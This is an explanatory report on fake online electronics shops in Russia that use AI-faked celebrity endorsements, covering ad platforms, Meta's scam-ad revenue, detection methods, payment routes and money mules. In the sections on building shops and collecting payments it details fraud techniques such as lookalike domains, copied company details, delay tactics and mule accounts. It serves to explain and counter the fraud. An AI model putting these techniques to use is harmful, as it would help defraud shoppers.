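Telegram remains an important channel, with around 90 million users in Russia, according to The Moscow Times. Sarycheva reports in *Рекламодатели вернулись в Telegram* that advertisers' budgets there grew by 11% between April and May. People clicked on the advertisements over 20% more often, and each click cost 10% less, which helps dishonest advertisers as well as honest ones. But Cherkesova reports in *Рекламодатели вложили в Max более 1 млрд рублей* that over half a year, budgets on Telegram fell by 22%, while advertisers put more than a billion roubles into MAX.

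MAX grew from a very low base. The technology site CNews, in *Рекламодатели массово ринулись в «Макс»* (2026), reports that the number of advertisers on MAX rose 18-fold between January and May by one count and 7.5-fold by the advertising platform eLama's count. The lower figure fits the other data better, because average spending rose 4.7-fold, and 4.7 times 7.5 is about 35, close to the reported 37-fold rise in total spending. The cyberpolice publish their warnings on MAX, which is also a growing market for advertisements, but none of these figures measures how many of the advertisements are fraudulent.

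The state still plans to advertise on the restricted platforms. In October, Rosveksel, a partly state-owned platform for buying gold, sought an agency for a campaign worth up to 400 million roubles. Much of the money could go to bloggers on Telegram and YouTube, as CNews reports in *Цифровая платформа с госучастием для покупки золота* (2026). Celebrity recommendations are therefore still common on Telegram, and a fake one does not stand out.

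Fines for advertising on Telegram and YouTube begin on 1 January 2027. The business news outlet RBC reports in *Рекламные агентства оценили последствия штрафов ФАС за рекламу в Telegram и YouTube* (2026) that advertising agencies expect part of the market to move into a "grey zone", where clients buy advertising at their own risk because they have few alternatives. The fines will put more pressure on honest companies than on fraudsters, who already risk prosecution for fraud and try not to be identified.

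### What the advertisement identifier changes

Since September 2022, Russia has also required online advertisements to carry the word "advertisement", details of the advertiser and a code, usually marked "erid". A data operator issues the code and sends details of the advertisement to a register kept by Roskomnadzor. The Lenta.ru page that warned of celebrity fraud in November carries one such advertisement, for the video service VK Video. The advertisement names the company behind it and ends with "erid" and an eleven-character code.

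The identifier makes an honest advertisement easier to trace. Fraudsters can leave it out, copy one from somebody else's advertisement or register through a company that exists only on paper. Shoppers can't tell anything from the identifier unless somebody checks it against the register. Even a correct identifier shows only that somebody registered the advertisement, not that the goods exist or that the celebrity agreed to appear.

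A missing label is a better clue, though the ban may make it less useful. The blogger in the Telegram case said the fitness advertisement had a contract and proper labelling, but the FAS opened proceedings anyway. From January, honest advertisers who stay on Telegram may see little reason to label their advertisements, because a label helps to document a breach of the ban. If many stop labelling, unlabelled advertisements will become normal there, and shoppers will learn less from a missing label.

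### Celebrities in known cases

The best-known fake of a celebrity offering electronics appeared on TikTok in October 2023. In it, an AI-altered version of MrBeast, the American YouTuber Jimmy Donaldson, told viewers that they could get an iPhone 15 Pro for two dollars. Donaldson is famous for giving away expensive prizes, so the offer was more believable from him than it would have been from most celebrities. He complained publicly about the clip, and TikTok removed it. Because two dollars is such a small sum, the fraudsters probably wanted to collect card details or charge buyers again later, whereas the fake shop in the Russian scheme takes the whole price at once.

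The Russian warnings are less specific. In Vesti.ru's account of Petr Shcherbachenko's November warning, *Эксперт предупредил о фальшивой рекламе товаров и инвестиций с участием звезд* (Feshchuk, 2026), he says that AI can imitate a celebrity's manner of speaking as well as the face and voice, but he doesn't name any celebrities. Neither he nor the ministry has linked a particular Russian star to a particular fake electronics advertisement, so their statements don't show how good the clips are or where they ran.

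Firmer evidence comes from Moldova, where police warned on 4 July 2025 of a growing number of paid social media posts with deepfakes of politicians and other well-known people. The warning, Inspectoratul General al Poliției's *Creșterea numărului de anunțuri sponsorizate cu conținut „deepfake” pe rețelele de socializare* (2025), lists fictitious products among the advertised items, but mainly describes investment fraud. Viewers who click reach a form requesting their name, phone number or card details. A caller, most often speaking Russian, then promises large profits from a small first payment. Victims send money abroad or install a program that gives the caller control of their device.

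The Moldovan police recorded more than 300 such cases in the first half of 2025, with losses of over 100 million lei. The average loss was roughly 330,000 lei, or nearly $20,000, far more than the price of a phone. These cases confirm that fraudsters pay to distribute celebrity deepfakes and profit from the victims they reach. The police gave no separate count for fictitious goods, so it is unclear how often the same method is used to sell them. The police send removal requests to platforms and hosting companies every week, so new material evidently keeps appearing.

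### What platforms earn from fraudulent advertising

Critics argue that platforms tolerate such advertisements because they earn money from them. Most of the evidence comes from Meta documents described in a Reuters article of 6 November 2025. The Pulitzer Prize page for the winning work, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, reproduces the article. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion scam advertisements a day.

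The $16 billion covers illegal gambling and prohibited products as well as scams. Meta earned $7 billion a year from scam advertisements it considered "high risk", according to a later Reuters article carried by LexisNexis. This narrower figure still covers many kinds of fraud, and the documents do not single out fake shops or celebrity deepfakes.

Meta's managers were not allowed to take action that could cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue, according to PhoneArena's *Meta is cashing in billions on the scam ads you keep seeing*. Meta also expected fines of up to $1 billion, while one category of scam advertisements earned it $3.5 billion every six months, according to the Reuters text in Gulf Times. On those numbers, paying the fines would have been cheaper than losing the revenue. Meta did plan to reduce the share of its revenue that came from scams, according to the same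 documents, but it worried that an abrupt fall would upset its business projections.

Meta replied that the documents present "a selective view" that distorts its approach by focusing on its attempts to measure fraud and leaving out much of what it did about it. The objection has some force, because a company that wants to reduce fraud has to estimate it, and a broad first estimate may include legitimate advertisements. But the objection does not explain the limit on lost revenue, which concerned how much Meta was willing to do. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* described the result as a frustrating stalemate between the company and its critics.

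Two US senators asked the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Meta. In December 2025, Reuters reported that about $3 billion of Meta's $18 billion in advertising revenue from China in 2024 came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other prohibited content. According to Fortune (2025), Rob Leathern, who ran Meta's business integrity operations until 2019, saw a conflict between revenue and consumer protection in the findings. In October 2026, Rhode Island sued Meta, alleging that it had profited from scam advertisements and helped to create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*).

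On 3 December 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, reached the preliminary view that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Its investigators had found millions of deceptive advertisements with billions of views in the EU. The Commission accused Meta of failing to take proper account of particular methods, including AI-generated public figures who claim to have made money from bogus investments (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission*). It also said the risk had remained "largely unchanged" through Meta's first four annual assessments. Meta firmly rejected the findings and can respond before any final decision.

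The documents cover only Meta, an American company whose platforms Russia has banned. VKontakte, Telegram and MAX also earn money from selling advertisements, so they face a similar temptation, but the documents don't show how they respond to it.

### Matching faces against those of celebrities

One countermeasure checks advertisements for a celebrity's face instead of for signs of AI. A face-recognition model turns a picture of a face into a long list of numbers, and two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. The platform stores a list for each enrolled celebrity. It then converts any faces in frames from a suspicious advertisement in the same way and compares the results with the stored lists. If the difference is small enough, the system reports a match.

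Matching faces in advertisements to pictures of celebrities becomes easier as fakes grow more convincing, whereas deepfake detectors look for faults that disappear as generators improve. But a genuine endorsement matches too, so the platform needs further evidence of fraud, such as a suspicious account or linked page. When Meta began testing face matching in October 2024, it checked only advertisements that its systems had already flagged as suspicious, comparing the faces in them with the celebrities' Facebook and Instagram profile pictures.

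The main limit of face matching is that it doesn't protect a Russian actor whom the platform has never enrolled. It also can't match a clip that uses only the actor's cloned voice, because there is no face in it. How well the method works is unclear. In its reply to the Commission, Meta cited its AI tools against "celeb bait", the industry's term for advertisements that misuse a celebrity's image. The removal totals that ABC News quotes cover all kinds of scams, so they cannot be used to measure the effect of face matching alone.

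### Who must check the advertiser and who bears the loss

Russia's identifier system relies on the advertiser to register each advertisement under a real name. The European Union's Digital Services Act instead puts the main duty on very large platforms, which must assess and reduce the risks of their own services. The European Commission now wants Meta to identify more reliably who is behind the advertisements it shows and to make suspected scams easier to report.

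The EU can also impose much larger penalties than Russia, where the largest fine for advertising on a prohibited platform is 500,000 roubles. The EU can fine a company up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue for a confirmed breach. Meta's revenue exceeded $200 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be more than $12 billion. That is well above the $1 billion in fines that Meta had expected and the $7 billion it earned in a year from high-risk scam advertisements. The actual fine, if there is one, may be far lower.

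Fines do not repay victims, but in November 2025 EU negotiators agreed on payment rules that would shift some of the losses to platforms. A platform that knew about fraudulent content and left it online would have to compensate banks and other payment companies that had refunded the victims. Advertisers of financial services would also have to show very large platforms that they are authorised to offer those services. That check would apply to advertisements for the bogus investments in the Moldovan cases, but not to those for a shop that claims to sell phones.

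## How the fake shops are built and why the offer persuades

The advertisement links to a website or social media page that must look like a working shop until the buyer has paid. Fraudsters can assemble it from ready-made parts, most of which were already cheap before generative AI.

### From the domain to the checkout

A fake website's operator first needs a domain, or web address, which often costs no more than a few hundred roubles a year. Some operators choose an address almost identical to a known shop's. Anton Nemkin, a State Duma deputy who works on digital policy, told RIA Novosti that the two may differ by only one or two letters, Prime reported on 2 November. Alexander Vurasko of the Russian security company Solar told RT in October that fraudsters also replace letters with digits or with similar-looking characters from another alphabet. A Cyrillic "а" looks the same as a Latin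 "a", but computers treat them as different characters, so addresses that differ only in that letter lead to different sites.

A fake shop can easily get the padlock that browsers show for an encrypted connection, because services such as Let's Encrypt issue the necessary certificate free to anyone who controls the domain. The encryption protects data on its way to the site, even if a fraudster runs the site.

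Free shop software supplies the product pages, basket and order form. The operator can fill the pages with photographs and descriptions copied from a real retailer. According to Vurasko, some fraudsters copy whole marketplace pages, including the sections for discounts and special offers.

Russian law requires online sellers to publish their legal name, address and state registration number. Vurasko lists missing contact and company details among the signs of a fake shop, but a more careful operator can copy a real company's details from the public register. The registration number is then genuine, although the company may have no connection to the shop.

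Planted reviews and stock counters make the shop look busy. Nemkin described both in an August interview reported by RT, along with a checkout that asks the buyer to register and pay. Vurasko says operators often suggest completing the purchase through a link in a messaging app, or sending the prepayment to a card or an electronic wallet.

According to Nemkin, the seller stops replying once the money arrives, and the site or account disappears. The shops in the ministry's October warning keep customers waiting for a month, so a chat service that answers questions about late parcels is more useful to their operators.

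### Copied brands, invented names and stolen cards

A fake shop can use a known brand or an invented name. *Фалшиви онлайн търговци никнат като гъби с помощта на AI и криптоборси* (2026), from the Bulgarian news site Mediapool, opens with an example of each: a world-famous brand holding a big sale, and a new fashion house with an incredible offer for its first customers.

A fake shop that copies a brand benefits from the brand's reputation, but the brand's owner has a reason to look for it and have it removed, and buyers can compare its offer with the one on the real site. An invented shop avoids both risks but has no established reputation to use, so a celebrity's recommendation probably helps it more. The ministry's published text does not show which kind of shop the ministry had in mind.

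The October warning describes shops that take payment and deliver nothing. An order form can also collect card details, which a thief can use for further payments. Nemkin said some fake shops try to obtain these details.

Of the fraudulent sites tracked by the Russian security company F6, 60.1% persuaded people to send money under some pretext, 38.5% stole data such as card details, and 1.4% spread malicious software, according to Kommersant's *В третьем квартале доля мошеннических ресурсов составила 5,7% от их общего числа* (2026). The first group includes many pretexts besides shopping, so 60.1% is not the share of fake shops. In one unnamed scheme, the average payment rose from 7,700 roubles in mid-November 2025 to 10,100 roubles (about $120) a year later.

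### What AI has made cheaper

Which?'s *5 ways AI is being misused to fuel online shopping scams* describes online tools that build an entire website, with texts, pictures, shop and checkout, from a few prompts. Bots can add comments and likes from followers who do not exist, and fraudsters use AI to write thousands of favourable reviews. The savings vary from part to part:

| Part of the scheme | Before generative AI | What AI changes |
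|---|---|---|
| Domain and certificate | Cheap or free | Very little |
| Design and checkout | Free software and copied pages | Less technical work, and a different design for each shop |
| Product pictures | Copied from real sellers | New pictures, including of products that don't exist |
| Descriptions and reviews | Copied, bought or badly translated | Fluent, varied text in any quantity |
| Customer chat | Paid staff, or no answer | Automatic replies at any hour |
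| Celebrity's recommendation | A lookalike, or old footage with a misleading caption | A video in which the celebrity appears to name the shop |

AI has therefore helped scammers more with persuading buyers than with building the shop. It also removes some familiar warning signs. Vurasko still lists poor design and mistakes in the text as signs of a fake, but a language model can correct the text in seconds. Shops with original pictures and wording are also harder to find by searching for copied material.

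### Networks of shops

Fake shops were already cheap to build, and the best evidence is BogusBazaar, a network that the German security company Security Research Labs described in *BogusBazaar* (2024). The network had operated since 2021, before ChatGPT appeared, and had used more than 75,000 domains, of which about 22,500 were active in April 2024. Many of the domains had expired under earlier owners and still had a good reputation with Google.

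A core team maintained the software and servers, while franchisees ran the shops. A typical server hosted about 200 of them. The shops mainly offered shoes and clothing at low prices, and took more than a million orders from about 850,000 people, mostly in Western Europe and the United States. Some shops collected card details on a false payment page. Others took the money through a real payment service and sent nothing or a cheap imitation.

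The orders were worth an estimated $50 million in total, or roughly $50 each, although some payments failed. Because each order was small, the network depended on volume, and losing any one shop mattered little. A shop that sells phones or washing machines can take several times as much from each buyer.

*GhostVendors Exposed* (2025), a later investigation by the American security company Silent Push, described the same approach combined with paid advertising. More than 4,000 domains imitated well-known brands and attracted buyers through Facebook advertisements. The operators ran each campaign briefly. Once they stopped, the advertisements disappeared from Meta's public ad library, which made the network harder to trace.

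Newcomers don't need to build any of this themselves. Anna Vyatkina of the Russian security company Positive Technologies told ComNews (*Хорошо забытое старое*, 2026) that criminal markets offer ready-made phishing kits and rent out the infrastructure. A customer can adapt a site to the chosen victims and replace it if it gets blocked.

### Automatic detection

Anti-phishing software often compares a suspicious page with the brand it imitates. This does not work for an invented shop, which imitates no brand. In *Beyond Phish* (2023), Bitaab, Cho and colleagues collected fraudulent commercial sites that were not phishing sites, including fake shops, false charities and cryptocurrency frauds. Google Safe Browsing, the warning system built into several browsers, recognised 0.46% of them.

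The researchers then trained a classifier on features chosen by studying such sites. On sites it had not seen before, it caught 98.34% of the fraudulent sites and wrongly flagged 1.34% of the honest ones. On real data labelled by hand at two companies, it caught 94.88% and wrongly flagged 2.46%.

These are good results, but false alarms remain a problem, as they do with deepfake detectors. If 100 of 10,000 shops are fake, a classifier with the second pair of rates would catch about 95 of them but also flag about 244 honest shops. Only 28% of its flags would be correct, so a person would still have to check them. The classifier predates the widespread use of AI to write shop pages, so some of its features may no longer be useful.

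### Russian counts for the first half of 2026

Three Russian security companies, Solar, F6 and BI.ZONE, have published figures on fraudulent sites in the first half of 2026. All three sell services that find such sites and get them removed, so they benefit when the threat looks serious and their work looks effective. Vurasko, whom RT introduces as a cyber expert, is director of development at Solar AURA, the Solar unit that produced the company's figure.

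| Company | What it counted | Change from the first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | Phishing sites that Solar AURA found and blocked | Up 10% |
| BI.ZONE | Phishing domains that BI.ZONE found and blocked | Down 73% |
| F6 | Scam sites for each brand, on average | Up 15% |

According to *Взялись за старое* (Open Systems, 2026), Solar's figure covers the sites that its own service detected and blocked. Vurasko told ComNews that the company had automated detection and blocking, with very little human work now involved. Some of the 10% may therefore reflect better detection rather than more fraud.

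CNews' *Bi.Zone* (2026) reports that BI.ZONE blocked just over 13,500 domains, and implies about 50,000 a year earlier. The company says fraudsters now put several attacks on one domain, each on its own subdomain with a page adapted to particular victims. The number of domains can therefore fall much faster than the number of fraudulent pages. F6's 15% figure, which CNews reported in September, covers sites that misuse a brand, so it excludes shops with invented names.

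The number of sites also shows little about how many people could have visited them. Solar says its average blocking time fell from 22 hours to 3.5. At that rate, the total time the sites were online would have fallen by about 82% (1.10 × 3.5 ÷ 22 = 0.175), even though there were 10% more of them. The real fall may be smaller, because this calculation leaves out undetected sites and, if Solar measures from detection, the time sites were online before that. A shop that never delivers can also stay online longer than a phishing page, because its customers have no reason to complain until the promised month is over.

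BI.ZONE also found that the share of leading Russian banks imitated by at least one phishing site fell from 90% in 2023 to 80% in 2024 and has stood at 70% since 2025, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported in July. Fraudsters now disguise their sites as marketplaces, online cinemas and other services where a request for card details seems normal. More than 80% of the phishing BI.ZONE detects still aims to steal money or bank details.

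The published figures are better evidence that scammers are moving away from imitating banks than that they are turning to marketplaces, because the figures include no count of fake marketplace sites. BI.ZONE suggests in CNews' *Bi.Zone: киберпреступники ищут обходные пути для атак на финансовую отрасль* (2026) that banks have become better at finding and blocking fakes. This is plausible, but it is also a convenient explanation for a company linked to Sber, Russia's largest bank. Solar reports that fake bank login pages are returning after several years in which its experts hardly saw any. Both companies can be right, because BI.ZONE counts each imitated bank once, however many fake sites copy it.

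The number of phishing sites blocked by Roskomnadzor fell during the year. Igor Bederov, founder of the investigation company Internet-Rozysk, told ComNews that the agency blocked more than 10,000 in March and more than 7,000 in May. Vedomosti's *РКН заблокировал свыше 2500 фишинговых ресурсов* (2026) gives a July figure of just over 2,500. Large automated campaigns may explain part of the spring peak, since Vurasko says Solar faced about two of them in March and April.

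Bederov also says fraudsters have left Russian domains. Addresses ending in .com rose from 3% of detected phishing sites in 2025 to 56% in the first half of 2026, while .ru fell from 21% to less than 1%. Russian registrars can't switch off a foreign domain, although Solar says foreign companies now respond faster to its requests.

Counts of websites leave out shops that exist only on social media. RWB, which owns the marketplace Wildberries, worked with Solar from January 2025 to June 2026 to find threats to its customers. According to CNews' *RWB* (2026), they identified 11,200 potentially dangerous sites and 12,100 sources on social media, but sent only 5,500 sites and 4,700 accounts for blocking. The larger figures evidently include many doubtful or harmless cases.

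F6 has also estimated what fraudsters earn by misusing Russian brands. Sostav's *Доходы мошенников от упоминания брендов в схемах обмана оценили в 1,1 млрд* (2026) puts the sum at 1.1 billion roubles a month, while Kommersant's *Доход мошенников от использования российских брендов превысил 1,1 млрд рублей* (2026) gives it in the headline without a time period. F6 found that 5.7% of web resources mentioning legitimate brands were used for fraud. Neither figure separates out shops that fail to deliver.

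### A low price with a reason

Electronics and appliances suit this fraud because a given model costs about the same everywhere, so buyers can immediately see how large the discount is. Nemkin describes discounts of 70% to 90%.

A discount that large can tempt even a suspicious buyer. Suppose a washing machine normally costs 40,000 roubles and a fake shop offers it for 12,000, a discount of 70%. A buyer who sees a 50% chance of fraud might value the offer at half of 40,000, or 20,000 roubles, which is still more than the price. In general, the offer looks worthwhile on average whenever the suspected chance of fraud is lower than the percentage discount. Most people dislike losing money more than this calculation allows, but it shows why mild doubt may not stop a purchase.

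The discount should make buyers suspicious, but a reason such as "delivery from abroad" helps to prevent that by giving the price an innocent explanation. This reason is believable in Russia because many foreign manufacturers left after 2022 and the government legalised parallel imports, which bring in branded goods without the manufacturer's consent. Unfamiliar sellers and long deliveries have since become more normal.

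An experiment suggests that the quality of a reason matters more when the request is larger. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had people ask to go ahead of others at a university photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a request without a reason, 93% to one with an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") and 94% to one where the person claimed to be in a rush. When the person had twenty pages, 24% agreed with either no reason or the empty one, and 42% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush. The groups were small and nobody was buying anything, but an expensive purchase is more like the larger request, so a fake shop probably needs a reason that makes sense.

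### "Only today" and "two items left"

"Only today" and "the promotion ends in an hour" are time limits, and "two items left" is a low-stock message. Honest shops use both too. *What Works in E-commerce* (2017), by Browne and Swarbrick-Jones, combined 6,700 experiments run by clients of Qubit, which sold software for adapting online shops to their visitors. Each experiment showed some visitors a changed version of a site and others the usual version. Low-stock messages raised revenue per visitor by an average of 2.9%, and time limits such as countdown clocks by 1.5%.

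These gains are small. A shop that earned 100,000 roubles from a group of visitors would earn 102,900 with stock messages. But the messages take a fraudster no work, because there is no stock to count and no sale to end. They may also help a fake shop more than an honest one, because buyers in a hurry may skip checks that would usually reassure them about an honest shop but might put them off a fake one.

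*The Impact of Price Frames on Consumer Decision Making* (Huck and Wallace, 2010) reports a laboratory experiment for Britain's Office of Fair Trading on how time limits and other sales practices affect buyers' choices. Students received money to spend in two simulated shops with different prices, and paid a little to visit the second. When the first shop's offer was available only on the first visit, they made worse choices than when they could return to it. Of the five sales practices tested, only drip pricing, which adds compulsory charges during the purchase, did more harm.

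A buyer who hears "only today" has a good reason to slow down, but pressure alone is weak evidence of fraud because so many real shops use it. In *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues searched about 11,000 shopping sites for manipulative design and found 1,818 examples, many of them countdowns or low-stock messages. They identified 183 sites where such messages were deceptive.

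### A famous endorser

A celebrity's recommendation can attract attention and lend trust, but experiments suggest that its effect varies greatly. Knoll and Matthes's *The Effectiveness of Celebrity Endorsements* (2017) combined 46 studies with 10,357 participants. It expressed effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' average attitudes divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The largest positive effect (*d* = 0.90) was for a male actor who suited the product and endorsed it implicitly, for example by appearing with it. Under the usual statistical assumptions, about 82% of people who saw such an endorsement would have a more positive attitude than the average person who did not.

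The worst case was a female model who did not suit the product and explicitly recommended it (*d* = −0.96). Celebrities also did worse on average than quality seals or awards. A fraudster who can fake any face can choose one that suits the goods, but the clip usually needs an explicit recommendation to send viewers to an unknown shop.

Effects on actual sales look more modest. Elberse and Verleun found in *The Economic Value of Celebrity Endorsements* (2012) that a company's sales rose by about 4% after it signed an athlete. An unknown shop might gain much more from a famous face, but the study didn't measure this, because it covered real endorsements of companies that already had customers and a reputation.

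### Experiments with fraudulent offers

*Call to Claim Your Prize* (Wood, Liu and colleagues, 2018) tested how fraud persuades by showing 211 adults a prize letter and asking how willing they would be to call a number to "activate" the prize. Versions of the letter differed in how much they used scarcity and authority. Of the participants, 48.8% showed some willingness to call, but the version they read made no measurable difference. People were more willing to call when they perceived a larger benefit and less willing when they perceived a greater risk.

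In a second experiment with 291 adults, the letter asked for an activation fee. Willingness fell, but about 26% were still prepared to call. The results suggest that the offer's appeal matters more than the pressure around it, so the discount would matter more to a fake shop than the countdown. But an experiment with 211 people can easily miss an effect as small as those in Qubit's tests, and the participants only said what they intended to do and risked no money.

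Authority did matter in an experiment with emails. In *Breaching the Human Firewall* (2015), Butavicius, Parsons and colleagues asked people to judge whether links in genuine and fraudulent emails were safe. Emails that appealed to authority were more convincing than those that appealed to scarcity or to what other people were doing. But a celebrity is a different kind of authority from an employer or a bank, and neither experiment used a shop or a faked video, so they don't show how much a deepfake contributes to a sale.

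## Full prepayment, the month's wait and the customs excuse

A buyer who accepts the offer pays the full price up front, waits a month and then hears that customs is holding the order. Full prepayment gets the scammer much more money than a deposit would. During the month's wait, the buyer has no reason to complain, and the shop can keep selling to others. After the delivery date, the customs story delays complaints further and gives buyers someone other than the seller to blame.

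### What a month is worth

Suppose a fake shop takes 20 orders a day at 45,000 roubles each and promises delivery in 30 days (these figures are invented). It will have collected 27 million roubles from 600 orders before the first delivery is due. The total is orders per day × price × days of waiting, so a shop that promised delivery in three days would have collected only 2.7 million roubles from 60 orders before its first delivery was due.

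A long wait puts some buyers off, but a shop that promises delivery in thirty days can collect orders for ten times as long as one that promises three. It therefore takes more money if it keeps more than a tenth of the orders. If the customs story then quiets the first buyers for another two weeks while the advertisements keep running, the shop gains 280 more orders, worth 12.6 million roubles.

A real scam shop would keep less than this. Advertising at 10,000 roubles per order would use up 6 million of the 27 million. Some buyers would become suspicious early, and the people who lend their bank accounts would want a share. The example shows how the delay works and is not an estimate of actual earnings.

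### Four ways to pay

In an ordinary card checkout, a bank or payment service under contract with the shop receives the money and usually passes it on within a few days. If the goods don't come, the buyer can ask for a chargeback, a reversal of the payment through the card system. The shop's bank then has to return the money and recover it from the shop if it can. The bank therefore has a reason to check shops before accepting them, although a fake shop can still be accepted by using a front company.

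Instant transfers by phone number go through the Faster Payments System (SBP), run by Russia's central bank. The money reaches the recipient within seconds. The bank carries out the transfer as soon as the customer starts it, and there is no quick way to reverse it, the radio station Govorit Moskva explains, citing Kommersant. Honest shops also accept SBP payments, often through a QR code, so a request for one isn't suspicious in itself.

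A transfer to a private card can look like a card purchase because both involve typing in a card number. But a chargeback for missing goods generally fails after a transfer, because the bank only had to move the money and did so correctly. Scammers can also use card details entered on a fake checkout page to start such a transfer. The buyer may notice this if the bank's confirmation message describes a transfer instead of a purchase.

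If a buyer pays through an intermediary that holds the money, such as a marketplace, a seller who sends nothing should not receive it. This protection depends on the intermediary being real and not automatically releasing the money before the month promised for delivery is over.

| Way of paying | Who holds the money before delivery | Speed | How the buyer can get it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card checkout | The shop's bank briefly, then the shop | Usually a few days to reach the shop | Refund from the shop, or chargeback |
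| Instant transfer by phone number | The recipient | Seconds | The recipient's consent or a court order |
| Transfer to a private card | The cardholder | Usually seconds or minutes | The recipient's consent or a court order |
| Protected payment | The intermediary | After the buyer confirms receipt | Refund from the intermediary |

On 21 October 2026, six days before the celebrity warning, the Interior Ministry advised against prepaying through anonymous payment systems, with electronic money or by transfer to a private person's card. Buyers who do so have no guarantee of receiving the goods or a refund, according to RT. The ministry also told buyers to be wary of a seller who offers a passport scan as proof of identity. The passport in the scan may be somebody else's.

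Bank of Russia figures for the second quarter of 2026 show how much of the money stolen from individuals came back by each route. They cover both payments made without the customer's consent and payments the customer was tricked into approving.

| Route | Average theft, roubles | Share returned |
|---|---|---|
| Bank cards | 5,500 | 13.3% |
| Accounts (online banking and money transfers) | 25,800 | 5.4% |
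| Faster Payments System | 21,200 | 2.1% |
| Electronic wallets | 9,400 | 19.5% |
| Transfers without opening an account | 143,000 | 0.0% |

The refunded share was more than six times as high for cards as for the Faster Payments System, but chargebacks may explain only part of the gap. The card figures also include thefts with stolen card details, and customers have a stronger claim to a refund for payments they never made. The high share for electronic wallets, which the ministry warns against, is based on only about 6,000 cases and may reflect a different mix of frauds.

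Russians are also moving away from bank cards, the payment method that allows chargebacks. Other methods made up 17.8% of the value of cashless payments in the third quarter, up 2.7 percentage points in three months, Vedomosti reports.

### The people who lend their accounts

Fraudsters would be easy to identify if they received buyers' money in their personal accounts, so most use money mules, known in Russia as droppers. According to Interfax (2026), a dropper gives the fraudsters a card or bank account for laundering stolen money, or withdraws the cash for them. Droppers usually receive a reward, though some don't know they are helping with a fraud.

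The money is typically withdrawn as cash or transferred to other accounts soon after it arrives. A large shop needs many receiving accounts, because many payments from strangers into one account may make the bank suspicious. If each account in the invented example could take 500,000 roubles before its bank blocked it, the shop would need 54 accounts to collect 27 million.

Since July 2025, Article 187 of the Criminal Code has made it a crime to hand over one's own card or account access for unlawful transactions in return for some gain, or to carry out such transactions on another person's instructions. These account holders face fines starting at 100,000 roubles. People who buy up other people's cards or use them for unlawful transactions face up to six years in prison. Account holders who are first-time offenders can escape liability if they actively help investigators and name the others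 involved, which gives police a way to trace the organiser. Someone who was deceived into lending a card hasn't committed the offence, but the deception may be difficult to prove.

In October 2026, the interior minister, Vladimir Kolokoltsev, said the number of teenagers involved in cybercrime had risen by 30% since the start of the year. He attributed this partly to the new liability for handing over payment instruments and phone numbers, Kommersant reports. Some of the rise may therefore reflect the wider law rather than a change in teenagers' behaviour.

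The central bank also puts pressure on large banks by ranking them on the share of stolen money in their transfers and the number of droppers among their customers. In February 2026 it was showing the rankings only to those banks, but its governor, Elvira Nabiullina, thought publishing them could be useful.

A law of 26 June 2026 will limit each person to 20 payment cards from 1 September 2027, according to *Anti-Fraud 2.0*, a summary by the law firm Pepeliaev Group. The limit will mainly affect people who open cards in bulk. In theory, three people with 20 cards each could still supply the 54 accounts in the example.

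### Why "stuck at customs" is plausible

The shop said at the start that the goods were cheap because they would come from abroad, so a long journey and a delay at customs seem plausible to the buyer. Customs officers do hold real parcels for missing documents or unpaid duty, and the length of the delay varies, so the seller can avoid giving a new date. Most buyers don't know whom to ask.

If a parcel really is delayed at customs, the buyer can usually follow it by entering its tracking number on the carrier's own website. A tracking page linked by the seller is weak evidence that the parcel exists, because the seller may have built the page. Customs officers or the carrier may ask the recipient for passport details or proof of the price. The recipient pays any duty through the carrier or an official service.

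If the shop imports goods in bulk and sells them inside Russia, the buyer has no part in the customs procedure. Even if the delay is genuine, Russia's consumer protection law entitles a buyer whose prepaid goods are late to demand a refund from a Russian seller and claim 0.5% of the prepayment for each day of delay. On 45,000 roubles, that is 225 roubles a day. This right is of little use against a seller nobody can find, but it makes a refusal to refund "because of customs" a warning sign in any shop.

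Fraudsters in Belarus have used customs earlier in the scheme, to explain the low price. The country's State Customs Committee has warned of an Instagram page that imitated an official customs account and ran targeted advertisements for cheap, supposedly confiscated smartphones, washing machines and refrigerators. Buyers followed a link and paid 50% to 100% in advance for home delivery, and the fraudsters then broke off contact. Similar offers appeared on Telegram channels with many subscribers and photographs of warehouses.

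According to the committee, Belarusian customs officers only seize illegally transported goods, a court decides whether to confiscate them, and only organisations on an approved list may sell them. Buyers can therefore tell that a customs account selling refrigerators is fake, however official it looks. The Russian excuse is harder to disprove because the buyer would have to find out whether a particular parcel exists.

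The Russian shops also keep buyers waiting after they pay, whereas the Belarusian fraudsters disappeared at once, so their victims could realise within days that they had been cheated and warn others.

### Is there a second payment?

No published account yet documents a seller in the October scheme demanding a "fee" to release goods supposedly held by customs, though a seller using that excuse could easily ask for one. The prepayment for transport that Vesti.ru reported on 31 October was part of the original purchase and had no stated connection with customs. The August messages demanding duty on parcels did not involve a shop that had already taken full payment.

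Fraudsters would still have reason to add a customs fee. Suppose a buyer has paid 45,000 roubles and is told that another 3,000 will release the goods. The 45,000 is already spent, so paying the fee looks worthwhile if the buyer sees more than about a 7% chance that the goods, worth at least 45,000, will then arrive (3,000 ÷ 45,000 = 0.067). Even a buyer who strongly suspects fraud might therefore pay. A request to send customs duty to a private card is a good reason to stop paying and call the bank.

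### What banks must do before the money leaves

Russian banks must check transfers for signs that the customer did not consent or consented because of deception. The Bank of Russia's order that took effect on 1 January 2026 lists 12 signs. Several depend on earlier reports about the recipient:

- The recipient appears in the central bank's database of fraudulent transfers.
- Since 1 March 2026, the recipient's details match an entry in the state anti-fraud system.
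- The bank's own records link the recipient to earlier fraud.
- Police have opened a documented criminal case against the recipient over such a transfer.

The month's wait weakens all of these checks. A payer's complaint can put the recipient's details into the database, according to an April notice from the Bank of Russia (2026). But buyers do not complain while they still expect a washing machine to arrive. A dropper with no history can therefore keep receiving money for weeks without triggering any of the four signs, unless the account has also been used in another fraud.

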